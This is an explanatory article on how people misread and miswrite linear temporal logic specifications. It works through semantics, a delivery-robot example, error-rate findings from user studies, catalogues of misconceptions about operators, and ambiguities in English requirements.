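# Human Errors in Reading and Writing Temporal Logic Specifications

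## What a temporal specification says and how it can be wrong

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how facts change over time, such as that something always holds, that it eventually happens, or that one thing lasts until another begins. Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known member, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Engineers have since used it for communication protocols, hardware synthesis, security and planning (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025, *LeanLTL*), and roboticists use it to specify missions.

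In each of these uses, a person writes a formula and a machine acts on it. A verifier checks a design against the formula, a synthesis tool builds a controller from it, and a learning agent earns reward for satisfying it. The result can be no better than the formula, and even people who work with the logic professionally get formulas wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to a research talk on robot planning, in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, though the audience knew something of the logic.

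### States, traces and operators

An LTL author first chooses atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are each true or false at a given moment. For a delivery robot, these might be *low* (the battery is low) and *dock* (the robot is at its charging dock). A state lists the propositions that are true at one moment. In the state {low}, the robot is away from its dock with a low battery. In {low, dock}, it is at the dock with a low battery, and in {}, it is away from the dock and its battery is not low.

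A trace is a sequence of states that represents one run of the system. In standard LTL, traces never end, so {} {low} {dock} stands for a run whose last state, {dock}, repeats forever. Greenman and colleagues use the same convention.

A formula is true or false at each position of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first position. A proposition on its own therefore constrains only the first state. Larger formulas use the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and temporal operators, five of which matter here.

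| Operator | True at position *i* when | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true at *i* and at every later position | G dock: {dock} {low, dock} {dock} | {dock} {dock} {} |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at *i* or at some later position | F dock: {} {low} {dock} {} | {} {low} |
| X φ (next) | φ is true at *i* + 1 | X dock: {} {dock} {} | {dock} {} |
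| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j* | low U dock: {low} {low} {dock} {} | {low} {low} |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at *i* and at every later position | low W dock: {low} {low} | {low} {} {dock} |

Some of these meanings differ from everyday English. F includes the present, so a robot already at its dock satisfies F *dock*. If the robot starts at the dock, *low* U *dock* is true immediately, whatever the battery level, because there is no earlier position where *low* must hold. The formula also allows *low* to stay true when *dock* becomes true, so {*low*} {*low*, *dock*} satisfies it too.

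U requires the awaited event to happen eventually, while W allows it never to happen. English uses "until" for both. Someone who tells a robot to stay in the yard until recalled does not usually mean that a recall must happen, so W is usually the right operator for that instruction.

### Finite traces and numeric signals

Many real runs end, as when a program terminates, a shift finishes or a log stops. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined what LTL formulas mean on such traces, and the resulting logic is called LTLf. Its syntax is the same as LTL's. In the grammar in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), X and U are still the only primitive temporal operators, with F and G as shorthand. But G now requires its condition to hold only through the last state, and the event that F or U requires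 must occur by then.

On a finite trace, the last state has no successor, so X has a strong and a weak version. Strong next, the usual X, is false in the last state. Weak next, which *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) defines as "this is the last state, or φ holds in the next one", is true there. On an infinite trace no state is the last, so the two versions are equivalent.

Some equivalences that hold in standard LTL, which is interpreted over infinite traces, fail on finite traces. For example, ¬X dock and X ¬dock are equivalent in standard LTL, but in the last state of a finite trace ¬X dock is true and X ¬dock is false, because X requires a next state. G(X dock) is an ordinary LTL formula, but no finite trace can satisfy it, because the last state has no next state.

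Nested operators change meaning more drastically between infinite and finite traces. On infinite traces, `G F dock` means that the robot returns to its dock infinitely often, and `F G dock` means that from some point on it never leaves. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on finite traces both formulas mean that `dock` is true in the last state. An author can therefore change what a formula requires just by moving it from one setting to the other.

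Finite traces can also make a specification easier to write. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), give the example of a philosopher who, if she decides to eat her ice cream, must do so before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually eats" is enough. On infinite traces, the specification needs a new proposition for "melted" and extra clauses saying that the ice cream melts, that it stays melted, and that she eats it before then if she decides to.

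Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* describes signal temporal logic (STL), which adds comparisons on real-valued signals and attaches time intervals to the operators. In their example, a signal's absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay below 1 for at least 300 time units.

### The delivery robot

Suppose the robot's owner asks for this: whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks. The natural formula is

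G(low → F dock).

The trace {} {low} {low} {dock} {} satisfies the formula because the implication holds at every position. Counting from 0, *low* is false at position 0 and from position 3 onwards, so the implication is true there. The battery is low at positions 1 and 2, and the implication holds at both because a visit to the dock follows at position 3.

In the trace {low} {dock} {} {low}, the robot docks at position 1, right after the battery is first low. At position 3 the battery is low again and stays low forever, but the robot never docks again. F dock is therefore false at position 3, which makes the implication false there and G false for the whole trace.

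The formula allows a robot to take a million steps to reach the dock, or to stay there for only one step and leave without charging. A robot whose battery never runs low satisfies the formula without docking at all, which is called vacuous satisfaction. The English sentence is just as permissive, and whether these runs are acceptable depends on what the owner wants.

Whether a log violates the formula also depends on the logic. A log that stops after {} {low} violates it under LTLf, because the trace is over and the robot did not dock. Under LTL, the same log is only the beginning of an infinite run, so it does not determine whether the formula holds.

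### Why tools cannot detect the wrong formula

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, the question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?", meaning whether it conforms to its specification, and the question for validation is "Was the right end product realized?"

Engineers need to validate requirements as well as products. *SWE-055*, the entry on requirements validation in NASA's software engineering handbook, cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. A ground software file supplied data in English units, in line with its requirements, but the interface documentation specified metric units. Checking the file against its requirements would not have caught the mismatch.

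Vin, Miller and Fremont represent a temporal formula φ by the set of traces that satisfy it; call this set L(φ). Let I be the set of traces that the formula's author would accept after seeing them and thinking them through. Validation means checking whether L(φ) = I.

A model checker tests whether every trace of a system model M belongs to L(φ). A synthesis tool looks for a system whose traces all belong to L(φ), whatever the environment does. A learning agent with φ as its objective gets reward for producing traces in L(φ). None of them receives I, which exists in the author's head and, in part, in an English sentence that they don't receive either.

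If φ is well formed but wrong, the tool works correctly but uses the wrong set of traces. Greenman and colleagues write that there are "no safeguards" in this case and that the tool will "blindly apply" the property. Software can flag some formulas that hardly anyone could have intended, such as one that no trace satisfies or no robot could achieve, but a formula can pass every such test and still describe the wrong behaviour.

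Counterexamples offer partial protection. When a verifier reports a run that violates the formula, an engineer may find the run acceptable and fix the formula. But Greenman and colleagues point out that no counterexample will appear if the system and the formula contain the same error. For example, if the robot's programmer and the person who wrote its specification both thought only about a battery that is low at switch-on, the controller and the formula will both cover only that case, and the verifier will report success.

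### Too little, too much, or something else

An authoring error is a mismatch between L(φ) and I. The formula accepts traces that the author would reject, rejects traces that the author would accept, or does both.

The formula **low → F dock** is too weak because, without G, it applies only at the first position. If the battery is fine at the start, the robot has no obligations, so {} {low}, in which it sits with a low battery forever, satisfies the formula. This mistake is easy to make because English requirements often omit "always". Errors involving G, most often a missing G, were the most common that Greenman and colleagues found when people translated English into LTL.

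G(low → X dock) is too strong. It requires the robot to be at the dock one step after any step at which the battery is low, so it rejects {} {low} {low} {dock} {}, a run that the owner would be happy with. A cruder example is G(low ∧ F dock), which has "and" where the author needed "if … then" and so requires the battery to be low at every step.

If the author instead writes **G(dock → F low)**, the two propositions are swapped, and the formula means that after every visit to the dock the battery will at some point be low. It accepts a robot that has a low battery forever and never docks. It rejects {low} {dock} {}, where the robot charges once and its battery is never low again.

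An overly strict formula tends to be noticed, because the verifier rejects a sound design and returns a counterexample that someone has to examine. In synthesis, such a formula may yield no controller at all, or a robot that never moves more than one step from its dock. If a formula is too weak, a faulty design can pass verification without producing a counterexample. Overly weak formulas are therefore more dangerous, at least in verification.

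Greenman and colleagues sort errors differently, using a code book of eleven tags that mostly record what the writer did, such as dropping or adding a G, confusing U with W, or putting a correct condition at the wrong position. The two schemes do not correspond one to one, because dropping the same operator can weaken or strengthen a formula, depending on where it was. Dropping G from G(low → F dock) weakens it. But if the requirement is only that a robot whose battery stays low forever should eventually dock, the formula is (G low) → F dock. Dropping G there gives low → F dock, which is stronger than the original because a single low reading at the start now triggers the obligation.

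### Slips and misconceptions

The same wrong formula can have different causes. The writer may have made a slip, such as typing the operands of U in the wrong order despite knowing what U means, or may have a misconception, which is a stable wrong belief about the logic. Someone who believes that U does not require the awaited event to happen, for example, will keep writing formulas on that basis. Greenman and colleagues borrow this distinction from educational psychology and stress that a wrong answer alone does not show whether the cause was a slip or a misconception. Finding the cause requires learning what the person was thinking, so one round of their study had participants reason aloud.

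Experts also make mistakes about U. In the paper that set out LTLf, De Giacomo and Vardi explain φ₁ U φ₂ in English as meaning that φ₁ will hold at some future instant and φ₂ holds until then. This reverses the two operands, though their formal definition, further down the same page, is correct. *Little Tricky Logic* mistakenly describes G(Red) U (¬Red), a common wrong answer in the surveys, as unsatisfiable. By the paper's own definition of U, any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies the formula, because ¬Red already holds at the first instant.

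A correct formula can also reflect a misconception. In (low U dock) ∧ F dock, the second half is redundant because U already requires dock to hold eventually. Greenman and colleagues read such redundancy as a hint that the writer mistakes U for W. A writer with this misconception who later omits F dock will think the formula no longer requires dock to hold eventually, although it still does.

Slips and misconceptions need different remedies. Rereading a formula catches slips but does little for a misconception, because the author rereads it with the same wrong belief that produced it. It works better to ask the author about a concrete case, such as whether a robot whose battery stays low forever and which never docks satisfies low U dock. Anyone who answers yes has misunderstood the U operator.

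### The order of work

Writing a specification that others can rely on takes several steps, in order. The writer first decides exactly what the English requirement means, because no formula can be right until that is settled. For the robot, this means deciding what charge level counts as low, whether "eventually" implies a deadline, and whether the robot only has to touch the dock or must stay and charge.

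Then the author writes the formula and runs the machine checks, which take little effort and can rule out a hopeless candidate before anyone spends time on it. Next, the author inspects example runs, some that the formula accepts and some that it rejects. This is the first step that compares the formula with what the author meant, and a single trace such as {} {low} is enough to expose a missing G. Finally, the people who will own the robot or work beside it, many of whom do not read logic, approve the specification.

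The sequence usually runs more than once. NASA lists failure to re-validate requirements as they change among the common problems in this work. If the owner decides in the second month that the robot should finish its current delivery before docking, that decision changes I, and the old formula, which was correct under the earlier I, has to be checked against the new one.

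## How often people misread and miswrite LTL

Most of the evidence on how often people get LTL wrong comes from two studies with Ben Greenman as first author. Greenman and colleagues published the first in October 2022, in a journal volume dated 2023. They could cite only two other user studies that touched on the question. Both compared specification languages, and neither examined why people struggle with LTL in particular. Their second study, published in 2024, added finite traces.

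### The tasks and the people

Both studies use three tasks. In the first, participants see a formula and a trace and decide whether the trace satisfies the formula. One survey question paired the formula *Red* with a trace in which a red light is off in the first state and on in all the others. The right answer is no, because a proposition by itself constrains only the first state. In the second task, participants translate a formula into English, as a reviewer does when reading someone else's specification. For example, ¬F ¬x becomes "x is always true". In the third, they translate English into a formula, as the author of a specification does. For example, "x holds after one or more steps" becomes X F x.

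Experts who write test questions tend to overlook what learners find hard. So for the first round, in spring 2020, Greenman and colleagues had 90 students in an applied logic course at a private US university write questions for each other. The students used Quizius, a system that steers students towards questions that have already produced disagreement while still trying out new ones. The class produced 177 translation questions and nearly 1,800 answers, from which the researchers drew 15 suspected misconceptions. The pandemic had cut that year's teaching of LTL to two lectures and a lab session, so the round is better seen as a search for good questions than as a measurement.

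Three more rounds tested the suspicions. In round 2, the next year's class of 57 students got 19 questions after four lectures, a lab and two assignments. Round 3 involved 29 researchers who had all encountered LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. To save them time, each got nine questions drawn at random from the same pool. In round 4, 11 students from the 2022 class explained their reasoning aloud on a video call as they answered. The questions in rounds 2 and 3 were about a panel of red, green and blue lights, and those in round 4 were about a toy locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

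Software marked the yes/no answers. In rounds 2 and 4, it also checked whether each written formula was logically equivalent to the expected one, so an unusual but correct formula got credit. People had to mark the English answers and the formulas from round 3, where researchers could use any notation.

Deciding why an answer was wrong always took human judgment. Two team members separately labelled batches of wrong formulas, compared results and revised their code book, repeating this process 18 times. On a final set of 28 formulas, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then labelled the rest while the other made spot checks. The team notes that such a score shows only that two coders share their biases. Others can relabel the formulas using the released data, *Accepted Artifact for Little Tricky Logic* (2022)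 and *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024).

### Error rates in the first study

The table gives the share of answers that were wrong. The percentages for the trace task are minimums because they are calculated from the paper's error counts, which include only the errors its authors could classify.

| Round | Participants | Judging a trace | LTL to English | English to LTL |
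|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 12% of 513 | 23% of 285 | 47% of 285 |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 3% of 116 | 15% of 87 | 28% of 58 |
| 4 | 11 students | 14% of 99 | 24% of 55 | 47% of 55 |

In every round, people made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. This is the most reliable comparison in the table because the same people did both, but it probably exaggerates the gap. Someone who translates r U g as "red is on until green is on" is marked correct whatever they believe "until" means, while a written formula can't be that vague. The two sets of questions also differed, and only one of the five English prompts had a matching formula among those people were asked to read.

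Ambiguous prompts may explain part of the gap between students and researchers, but not all of it. In round 2, 18 of the wrong formulas were correct under an unintended reading of the English. For example, one prompt said that the blue light "will turn on", and some students reasonably wrote that it must be off first. These answers account for about six of the 47 percentage points. The team then reworded the prompts, and the researchers gave only one such answer. However, the students in round 4 gave none and still got 47% wrong.

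The researchers got about 16 of 58 formulas wrong, or 28%. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 18% to 40%. That is too wide to say how much better the researchers did than the students, but even 18% is a high error rate for one-sentence requirements about a coloured light.

### Error rates in the second study

The 2024 study collected over 3,000 responses in five deployments. Two were in successive years of a UK university course on self-programming agents, where students had a lecture on LTL, a homework exercise and a lecture on LTLf before they took the finite-trace questions. A third was at a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics for AI, whose attendees included leading researchers. The last two were in one US course on embedded systems, where students answered a short introductory survey with only a textbook to learn from, then took a version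 of the first study's survey after a single lecture.

| Deployment | Respondents | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK course, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK course, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium, 2023 | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US course, before the lecture | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US course, after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

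The paper lists 22 respondents for the 2023 UK class, but its percentages are consistent only with 18.

Writing formulas was again the hardest of the three tasks for everyone. The researchers' lower scores in the last column don't show that they write worse formulas than undergraduates and master's students, because the groups worked under different conditions. The UK students had just been taught the logic and did the questions as homework. The symposium attendees heard a short talk that did not explain LTLf and had 15 minutes to answer. Only ten finished in that time. Eight more finished by the end of the event and six later that spring, some of whom may have been colleagues who got the link second-hand. Each person also got a random two of the five writing prompts, so the difficulty varied by chance.

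What counts as one answer also differs between rows. The finite-trace survey asked for two formulas per prompt, one for LTL and one for LTLf, and people with a wrong idea usually repeated it in both. In the US course, the survey before the lecture had two writing prompts, neither of which needed the until operator, and the survey after it had five harder ones. The drop from 66% to 63% may therefore understate how much the lecture helped.

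The finite-trace survey had two further tasks. One asked why a given finite trace fails a formula, and error rates were 20% and 4% in the two UK classes and 22% at the symposium. Most of the errors behind the 20% and 22% figures came from a badly designed multiple-choice question in which more than one option could apply, and the team switched to free text for 2024. The other task asked whether equations between formulas, such as ¬X a = X ¬a, hold in LTLf. The UK classes got 7% of these wrong and the symposium participants 21%. Some people rejected F a = a ∨ X F a, which is valid on both finite and infinite traces.

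### Which errors appear in which task

The mistakes differ by task. These counts add up rounds 2 to 4 of the first study, and one answer can carry several labels.

| Error | Judging a trace (728 answers) | LTL to English (427) | English to LTL (398) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G left out or added | 4 | 22 | 64 |
| F left out or added | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| U taken for W | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| U taken to switch its left side off | 11 | 21 | 0 |
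| Right condition, wrong state | 8 | 24 | 17 |
| F, G or U misused or swapped | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Other missing constraints | 4 | 7 | 42 |

In the LTL-to-English task, Greenman and colleagues counted 34 errors that confused U with W and 24 that involved the wrong state, although their summary names the wrong state as the most common error.

The second study added six kinds of error to this catalogue, two of which can occur only with finite traces. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) have since built a tutoring system around the catalogue. The first study also led to a change in the syntax of Alloy, a modelling language. In the examples below, r, g and b mean that the red, green and blue lights, respectively, are on. States are numbered from 0, and the last state shown repeats forever unless the trace is finite.

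### Missing always

One prompt required that any state with the red light on be followed by one with it off and then by one with it on again. The correct formula is G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)). A common wrong answer drops the G:

r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r).

In the trace {} {r}, the red light is off in state 0, which is enough to make the shorter formula true, even though the light comes on in state 1 and never goes off again. The trace violates the full formula at state 1. For each of the five prompts, at least one answer was missing a G.

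People reading LTL formulas tend to assume a G that is not there. Given r → X X X r, they wrote that whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later. The trace {} {r} {} satisfies the formula, because red is off at the start, but violates the rule they described. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon traces many of these errors to English, where one sentence can describe either a single event or a habit.

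Some participants also added an F in this way, judging that a trace satisfies *Red* if the light comes on at any point. Greenman and colleagues wondered whether these participants thought a trace could be read from any starting point, but nobody in the talk-aloud round reasoned that way.

People can also misread a formula that does have its G. Several described G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)) as "red blinks forever", but a trace in which red never comes on also satisfies it. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, and suggest that asking for one satisfying trace and one violating trace might have prevented the error.

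### Two wrong beliefs about until

Someone who mistakes U for W thinks that r U b is true of {r}, where red stays on forever and blue never comes on. The formula is false there because U requires b to happen. By the authors' count, half of the students in round 2, nine of the eleven in round 4, and two of the researchers made this mistake.

The other belief is that r must turn off when b turns on. The trace {r} {r, b} tests for this. It satisfies r U b because the formula doesn't restrict r once b is true, but people who hold this belief reject the trace.

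One survey formula, (r U b) ∧ G r, can reveal two misreadings of U. It means that red is always on and blue eventually comes on. Greenman and colleagues describe a characteristic wrong translation for each misreading. People who think blue may never come on translate the formula as "Red is always on", because on that reading G r already implies r U b. People who think red must go off when blue comes on translate it as "This statement can never be satisfied", because red going off would contradict G r.

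The second belief fits some English sentences but not others. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. The first robot may stay at the dock after charging, but the second one's motor is surely meant to stop on arrival. Specifying that requires *on* U (¬*on* ∧ *dest*), because *on* U *dest* also accepts {on} {on, dest}, in which the motor keeps running at the destination forever.

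Hardly any of the written formulas carry either label, but Greenman and colleagues still had little confidence that their participants could use U properly, because so many misapplied it in other ways. One frequent error was G r U ¬r, the formula that the first study wrongly calls unsatisfiable. It is equivalent to ¬r, since it holds on exactly the traces that start with red off. If red is on at the start, G r has to hold there, so red stays on forever and ¬r never becomes true.

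A satisfiability check can miss a wrong formula. For example, one prompt has the red light on "for zero or more states" and then off for good, which r U G ¬r expresses correctly. The incorrect answer G r U ¬r would pass the check because it is satisfiable. But it accepts {} {r}, where the light comes on after one state and stays on forever, and rejects {r} {}, where the light goes off after one state and stays off, as the prompt allows.

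In the second study, two students wrote a similar formula, G g U G ¬g, for the green version of the same prompt. The authors object that the left-hand G would force the green light on in every state. However, by the same argument as before, G g never has to hold, and the formula is equivalent to G ¬g. It therefore accepts the trace in which green is never on and wrongly rejects {g} {}.

Two answers from the symposium used F b U F b for "Blue is on in at least two states". That formula is equivalent to F b, so a trace where blue is on only once, such as {b} {}, satisfies it.

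### Conditions at the wrong state

In English, "and" often means "and then". In LTL, both sides of ∧ refer to the same state, and so do both sides of →. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, one of the researchers in Gordon's reanalysis wrote

¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r).

Red is clearly meant to be off, then come on, and then stay off for good. But G includes the present, so r ∧ G ¬r requires red to be on and off in the same state. No trace satisfies the formula, not even {r} {}. Putting an X before the G fixes this. Participants made the same mistake more often with implication, writing conclusions that would have been right if they applied one step later.

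Beginners also had trouble with X when they stacked it. For "Red cannot stay on for three states in a row", eight answers from the US course before the lecture, and three after it, were

G ¬X X X r.

These students read X X X r as "red is on for three states", but it refers only to the state three steps ahead. With the G in front, the formula means that red is off from state 3 onwards and does not constrain the first three states. So it accepts {r} {r} {r} {}, which the prompt forbids, and rejects {} {} {} {r} {}, where red is on only once. A correct formula is G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r).

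This belief may be easy to correct. In the first study, 95% of students in round 2 and all students in round 4 correctly answered a question about whether X also constrains the present state. Nobody at the symposium or in the UK course showed the belief, though their survey did not include the prompt that revealed it in the US course.

### Red is on in exactly one state

A student in round 1 wrote the prompt that has caught the most experts. It asks for a formula that has the red light on "in exactly one state", which need not be the first. The usual wrong answer is

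F(r ∧ X G ¬r).

The formula F(r ∧ X G ¬r) accepts traces in which the red light is on more than once, although it seems to follow the English closely. It requires red to be on in some state and off forever from the next state. It therefore describes only the last time red is on and doesn't constrain earlier states. In the trace {r} {} {r} {}, for example, red is on in states 0 and 2. The subformula r ∧ X G ¬r is false in state 0 because red comes back, but it is true in state 2 because red never returns. F requires only one such state, so the formula accepts the trace.

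The correct version is

¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r).

Again, only state 2 can make the right-hand side true. But U also requires ¬r in every state before state 2, and red is on in state 0, so the formula rejects the trace. F r ∧ G(r → X G ¬r) also works, because it requires red to come on at least once and to stay off after any state in which it is on.

In the first study, two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made this error. In the second, 14 people gave 24 such answers. Eight of those answers came from four symposium attendees, who each made the error in both LTL and LTLf. Each attendee saw two of the five prompts, so only about ten of the 24 attendees would have seen this one, and perhaps four in ten of those made this error. Greenman and colleagues also found the assumption in a published robotics paper and in research talks.

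The people writing these formulas seem to want an "eager" F, one that tests the rest of the condition at the first state where red is on. LTL's F can be satisfied at any state. The difference is easy to miss because it disappears in the simplest case. The code book of the first study gives F x as an underconstrained answer where (¬x) U x was expected, but the two formulas are equivalent. If x is ever true, there is a first state where it is true, and x is false at every state before that. The two forms differ only when the writer adds a further condition on the x state: F(x ∧ φ) requires φ at some x state, while (¬x) U (x ∧ φ) requires it at the first.

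Another wrong answer to the prompt shows how hard these formulas are to check by eye:

(¬r U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r).

The second half of the formula is much weaker than Greenman and colleagues explain. They write that the first half requires a red state and the second requires red to stay off after some red state, not necessarily the same one. But an implication is true wherever its left side is false, so any state with red off makes F(r → X G ¬r) true. The whole formula therefore requires only that red is on at some point and off at some point. It accepts {} {r}, in which red comes on and never goes off. Replacing → with ∧ would give the formula they describe.

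An example in the second study raises similar doubts. Four students wrote G F ¬g for the requirement that green be on for zero or more states and then off for good. The paper classifies this under unconstrained beginnings and says that green may flicker before it finally stays off. But G F ¬g does not require green to stay off at all, since a light that alternates between on and off forever satisfies it. The survey could not have revealed this, because every infinite trace in it ends in one state that repeats forever. On such traces G F ¬g and F G ¬g agree, since both depend only on the repeated state.

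These slips don't change the error rates, because every formula is a wrong answer to its prompt. But they do affect the catalogue, and any tool that reuses the paper's explanations would pass the slips on to learners.

### Errors about the length of a trace

Trace length was the most common specific source of error in the finite-trace survey, with 32 labelled answers. Consider

G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)).

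On infinite traces, the formula makes red alternate once it has come on. On finite traces, it means that red is never on. X is false in the last state, so each red state must be followed by another two steps later, which is impossible in a finite trace. For example, the trace {r} {} {r} fails at its last state, while a single state {} satisfies the formula. Seven people wrongly carried the infinite-trace reading over to LTLf, and one of them added that the trace must have at least three states.

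The reverse error is assuming that there must be a next state. Four people read r ∧ ¬X b as "red is on in the first state and blue is off in the second". The one-state trace {r} also satisfies the formula, because X b is false when there is no second state.

Weak next avoids demanding too many states, but it can also demand too few. For a light that is on in the first state, off in the second and alternates after that, nine answers had this form, with N for weak next:

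b ∧ G(b → N(¬b ∧ N b)).

The formula accepts the one-state trace {b}, although the prompt mentions a second state. The formula is correct in standard LTL with X in place of N. In LTLf the author needs both operators, and adding X ¬b as a condition at the start fixes the formula.

"Exactly one state" changes in the same way. On the finite trace {} {r}, red is on only in the last state, but the trace does not satisfy ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) because X requires a next state. In *Little Tricky Logics*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) showed the symposium a version with weak next, F r ∧ G(r → N G ¬r), which the trace satisfies.

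Six answers made the opposite mistake and applied finite-trace reasoning to LTL. The prompt asked for an LTL formula, if one exists, for "Green is on in the final state". All six gave F G g, which is correct in LTLf. LTL traces have no final state, so the expected answer was that the property cannot be expressed.

### How far the rates generalise

The percentages do not estimate how often a working engineer gets a requirement wrong. The researchers chose the questions for rounds 2 to 4 because they had produced the most misconceptions in round 1, which pushes the rates up. However, every prompt is one sentence about three on/off features, while a real specification combines dozens of requirements about interacting components. Greenman and colleagues expect longer formulas to cause further errors.

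Participants also worked without a solver. In round 2 the instructions told students to check only the syntax of their formulas, though some may have used their usual tools anyway. A satisfiability check would have shown that ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r) is unsatisfiable. It would not have caught the error in F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which is satisfiable and whose error shows only on a trace where red is on twice. Neither study measured how many errors would remain in ordinary use, when people have tools and time to think.

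Few institutions took part, and that seems to matter a great deal. All the students in the first study took the same course with the same instructor. The second study mentions in passing that the 2023 UK class took the first study's LTL survey as homework and got 92% right. On nearly the same questions, the round 2 students got about 76% right across all tasks, and the US embedded systems class got 64% right after its one lecture. The error rate therefore ranged from 8% to 36% between classes, which reflects preparation as much as the logic. No deployment focused on engineers in industry.

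The count of misconceptions is less certain than the count of wrong answers. Only the 11 students in round 4 explained their thinking aloud throughout. In the second study, the coders could not categorize 96 wrong answers because the respondent was confused about syntax, had not tried, or had written a formula too complicated to interpret. The coders measured their agreement on fewer than 30 answers for each survey.

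Some people who answer correctly also hold wrong beliefs about LTL. Greenman and colleagues spot-checked the correct formulas in the first study and found some with redundancies that suggest a misunderstanding, such as an F y added to x U y, but they did not count them.

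## Settling what the English requirement means

"The robot will deliver the parcel and recharge" sounds clear, but it doesn't specify whether the robot must deliver first. A human reader assumes an order without noticing. A formula either fixes the order or leaves it free, so an author who hasn't noticed the ambiguity will choose a reading by accident. To avoid this, the author writes a formula for each plausible reading, finds a trace that satisfies one formula and violates another, and asks whoever wrote the requirement whether that trace would be acceptable.

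### Implied meanings and "and"

Much of what people take from a sentence is implied rather than stated. Linguists call this kind of meaning an implicature, and they test for one by checking whether further words can cancel it without contradiction. Gordon uses the sentence "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset", which readers take to describe two events in that order. But "I got on my horse, and earlier I rode into the sunset" is not a contradiction, so the order is an implicature and the word "and" does not require it.

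The same is true of the delivery sentence, which could continue "but not necessarily in that order" without contradiction. The formula is F deliver ∧ F charge if the order is free, and F(deliver ∧ X F charge) if delivery must come first. The trace {charge} {deliver} {} satisfies the first formula but violates the second, because the robot never charges after delivering.

Cancellation shows only that the words allow either reading, so whoever writes the formula has to ask the requirement's writer which one they meant. If they meant the order, the formula must state it, because ∧ never means "and then".

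Linguists call the inference from "and" to "and then" conjunction buttressing. It is closely related to narrative time, the assumption that events happened in the order someone tells them. That assumption doesn't depend on the word "and". A list of things an engineer did yesterday also suggests an order, and adding "but not in that order" cancels that suggestion.

### "If", "after" and "the next"

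The consequence of an English conditional can also come later than its condition. "If the robot bumps into something, it stops" could mean that the robot stops in the same state, G(bump → stop), or in the next one, G(bump → X stop). The trace {bump} {stop} satisfies only the formula with X, and {bump, stop} {} satisfies only the one without it. A reader who pictures a physical robot will expect a delay between the bump and the stop.

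*An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, measured such expectations without asking anyone to write a formula. The study used HanforPL, a restricted form of English in which every sentence has a fixed formal meaning. Its 37 participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, judged whether timing diagrams met requirements written in HanforPL. The researchers excluded one person who had misunderstood the task.

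One sentence required that if R holds, S holds after at most one second. When a diagram showed S starting at the same time as R, only 47% of participants correctly accepted the diagram. The team suspects that the others expected a cause to come before its effect.

Some participants also read "if" as "if and only if". For the robot, that reading gives G(bump ↔ stop). The trace {stop}, in which the robot stops without having bumped into anything, violates this formula but satisfies G(bump → stop). In the study, 36% wrongly rejected a diagram in which S was true without R, and a quarter made the same error on both questions that tested for it.

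"After" doesn't specify how soon something must happen or how long it must last. For example, "After the robot docks, its light is on" could mean that the light only has to be on in the next state, written G(dock → X light), or that it has to stay on from then on, written G(dock → X G light). The trace {dock} {light} {} satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The writer might also accept a light that comes on later, as in {dock} {} {light}, in which case the formula would be G(dock → X F light).

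In HanforPL, "S holds afterwards" means that S holds immediately and for at least some time. Participants split almost evenly on whether S had to begin immediately, with 42% to 53% answering correctly across three questions. HanforPL's designers also gave "holds after at most *d* seconds" two meanings by oversight. The condition must stay true if the phrase stands alone, but only has to be true for a while if the phrase follows an "if". About 90% of participants understood the phrase correctly when it followed an "if", compared with 53% when it stood alone.

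Students had a different problem with "after" when it was a keyword for X. Some placed it between two conditions, as in English. Greenman and colleagues renamed the keyword for the following year's class.

"The next" can refer to the next state or to the next event of some kind. "Whenever the battery is low, the next stop is the dock" might mean that the robot is stopped at its dock one state later:

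G(low → X(stop ∧ dock)).

More likely, it means that wherever the robot next stops will be the dock, however long that takes:

G(low → X(¬stop W (stop ∧ dock))).

The trace {low} {} {stop, dock} satisfies only the formula with W, because the robot needs two steps to get there.

What "next" refers to also depends on where counting starts. Gordon (2024), in *The Linguistics of Programming*, compares this with a code comment about "the next line of code", which refers to a different line if someone moves the comment. The blinking-light prompt from the LTL survey, in which each red state must be followed by one with red off and then one with red on, uses "next" in this way. One researcher answered

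F r → X(¬r ∧ X r).

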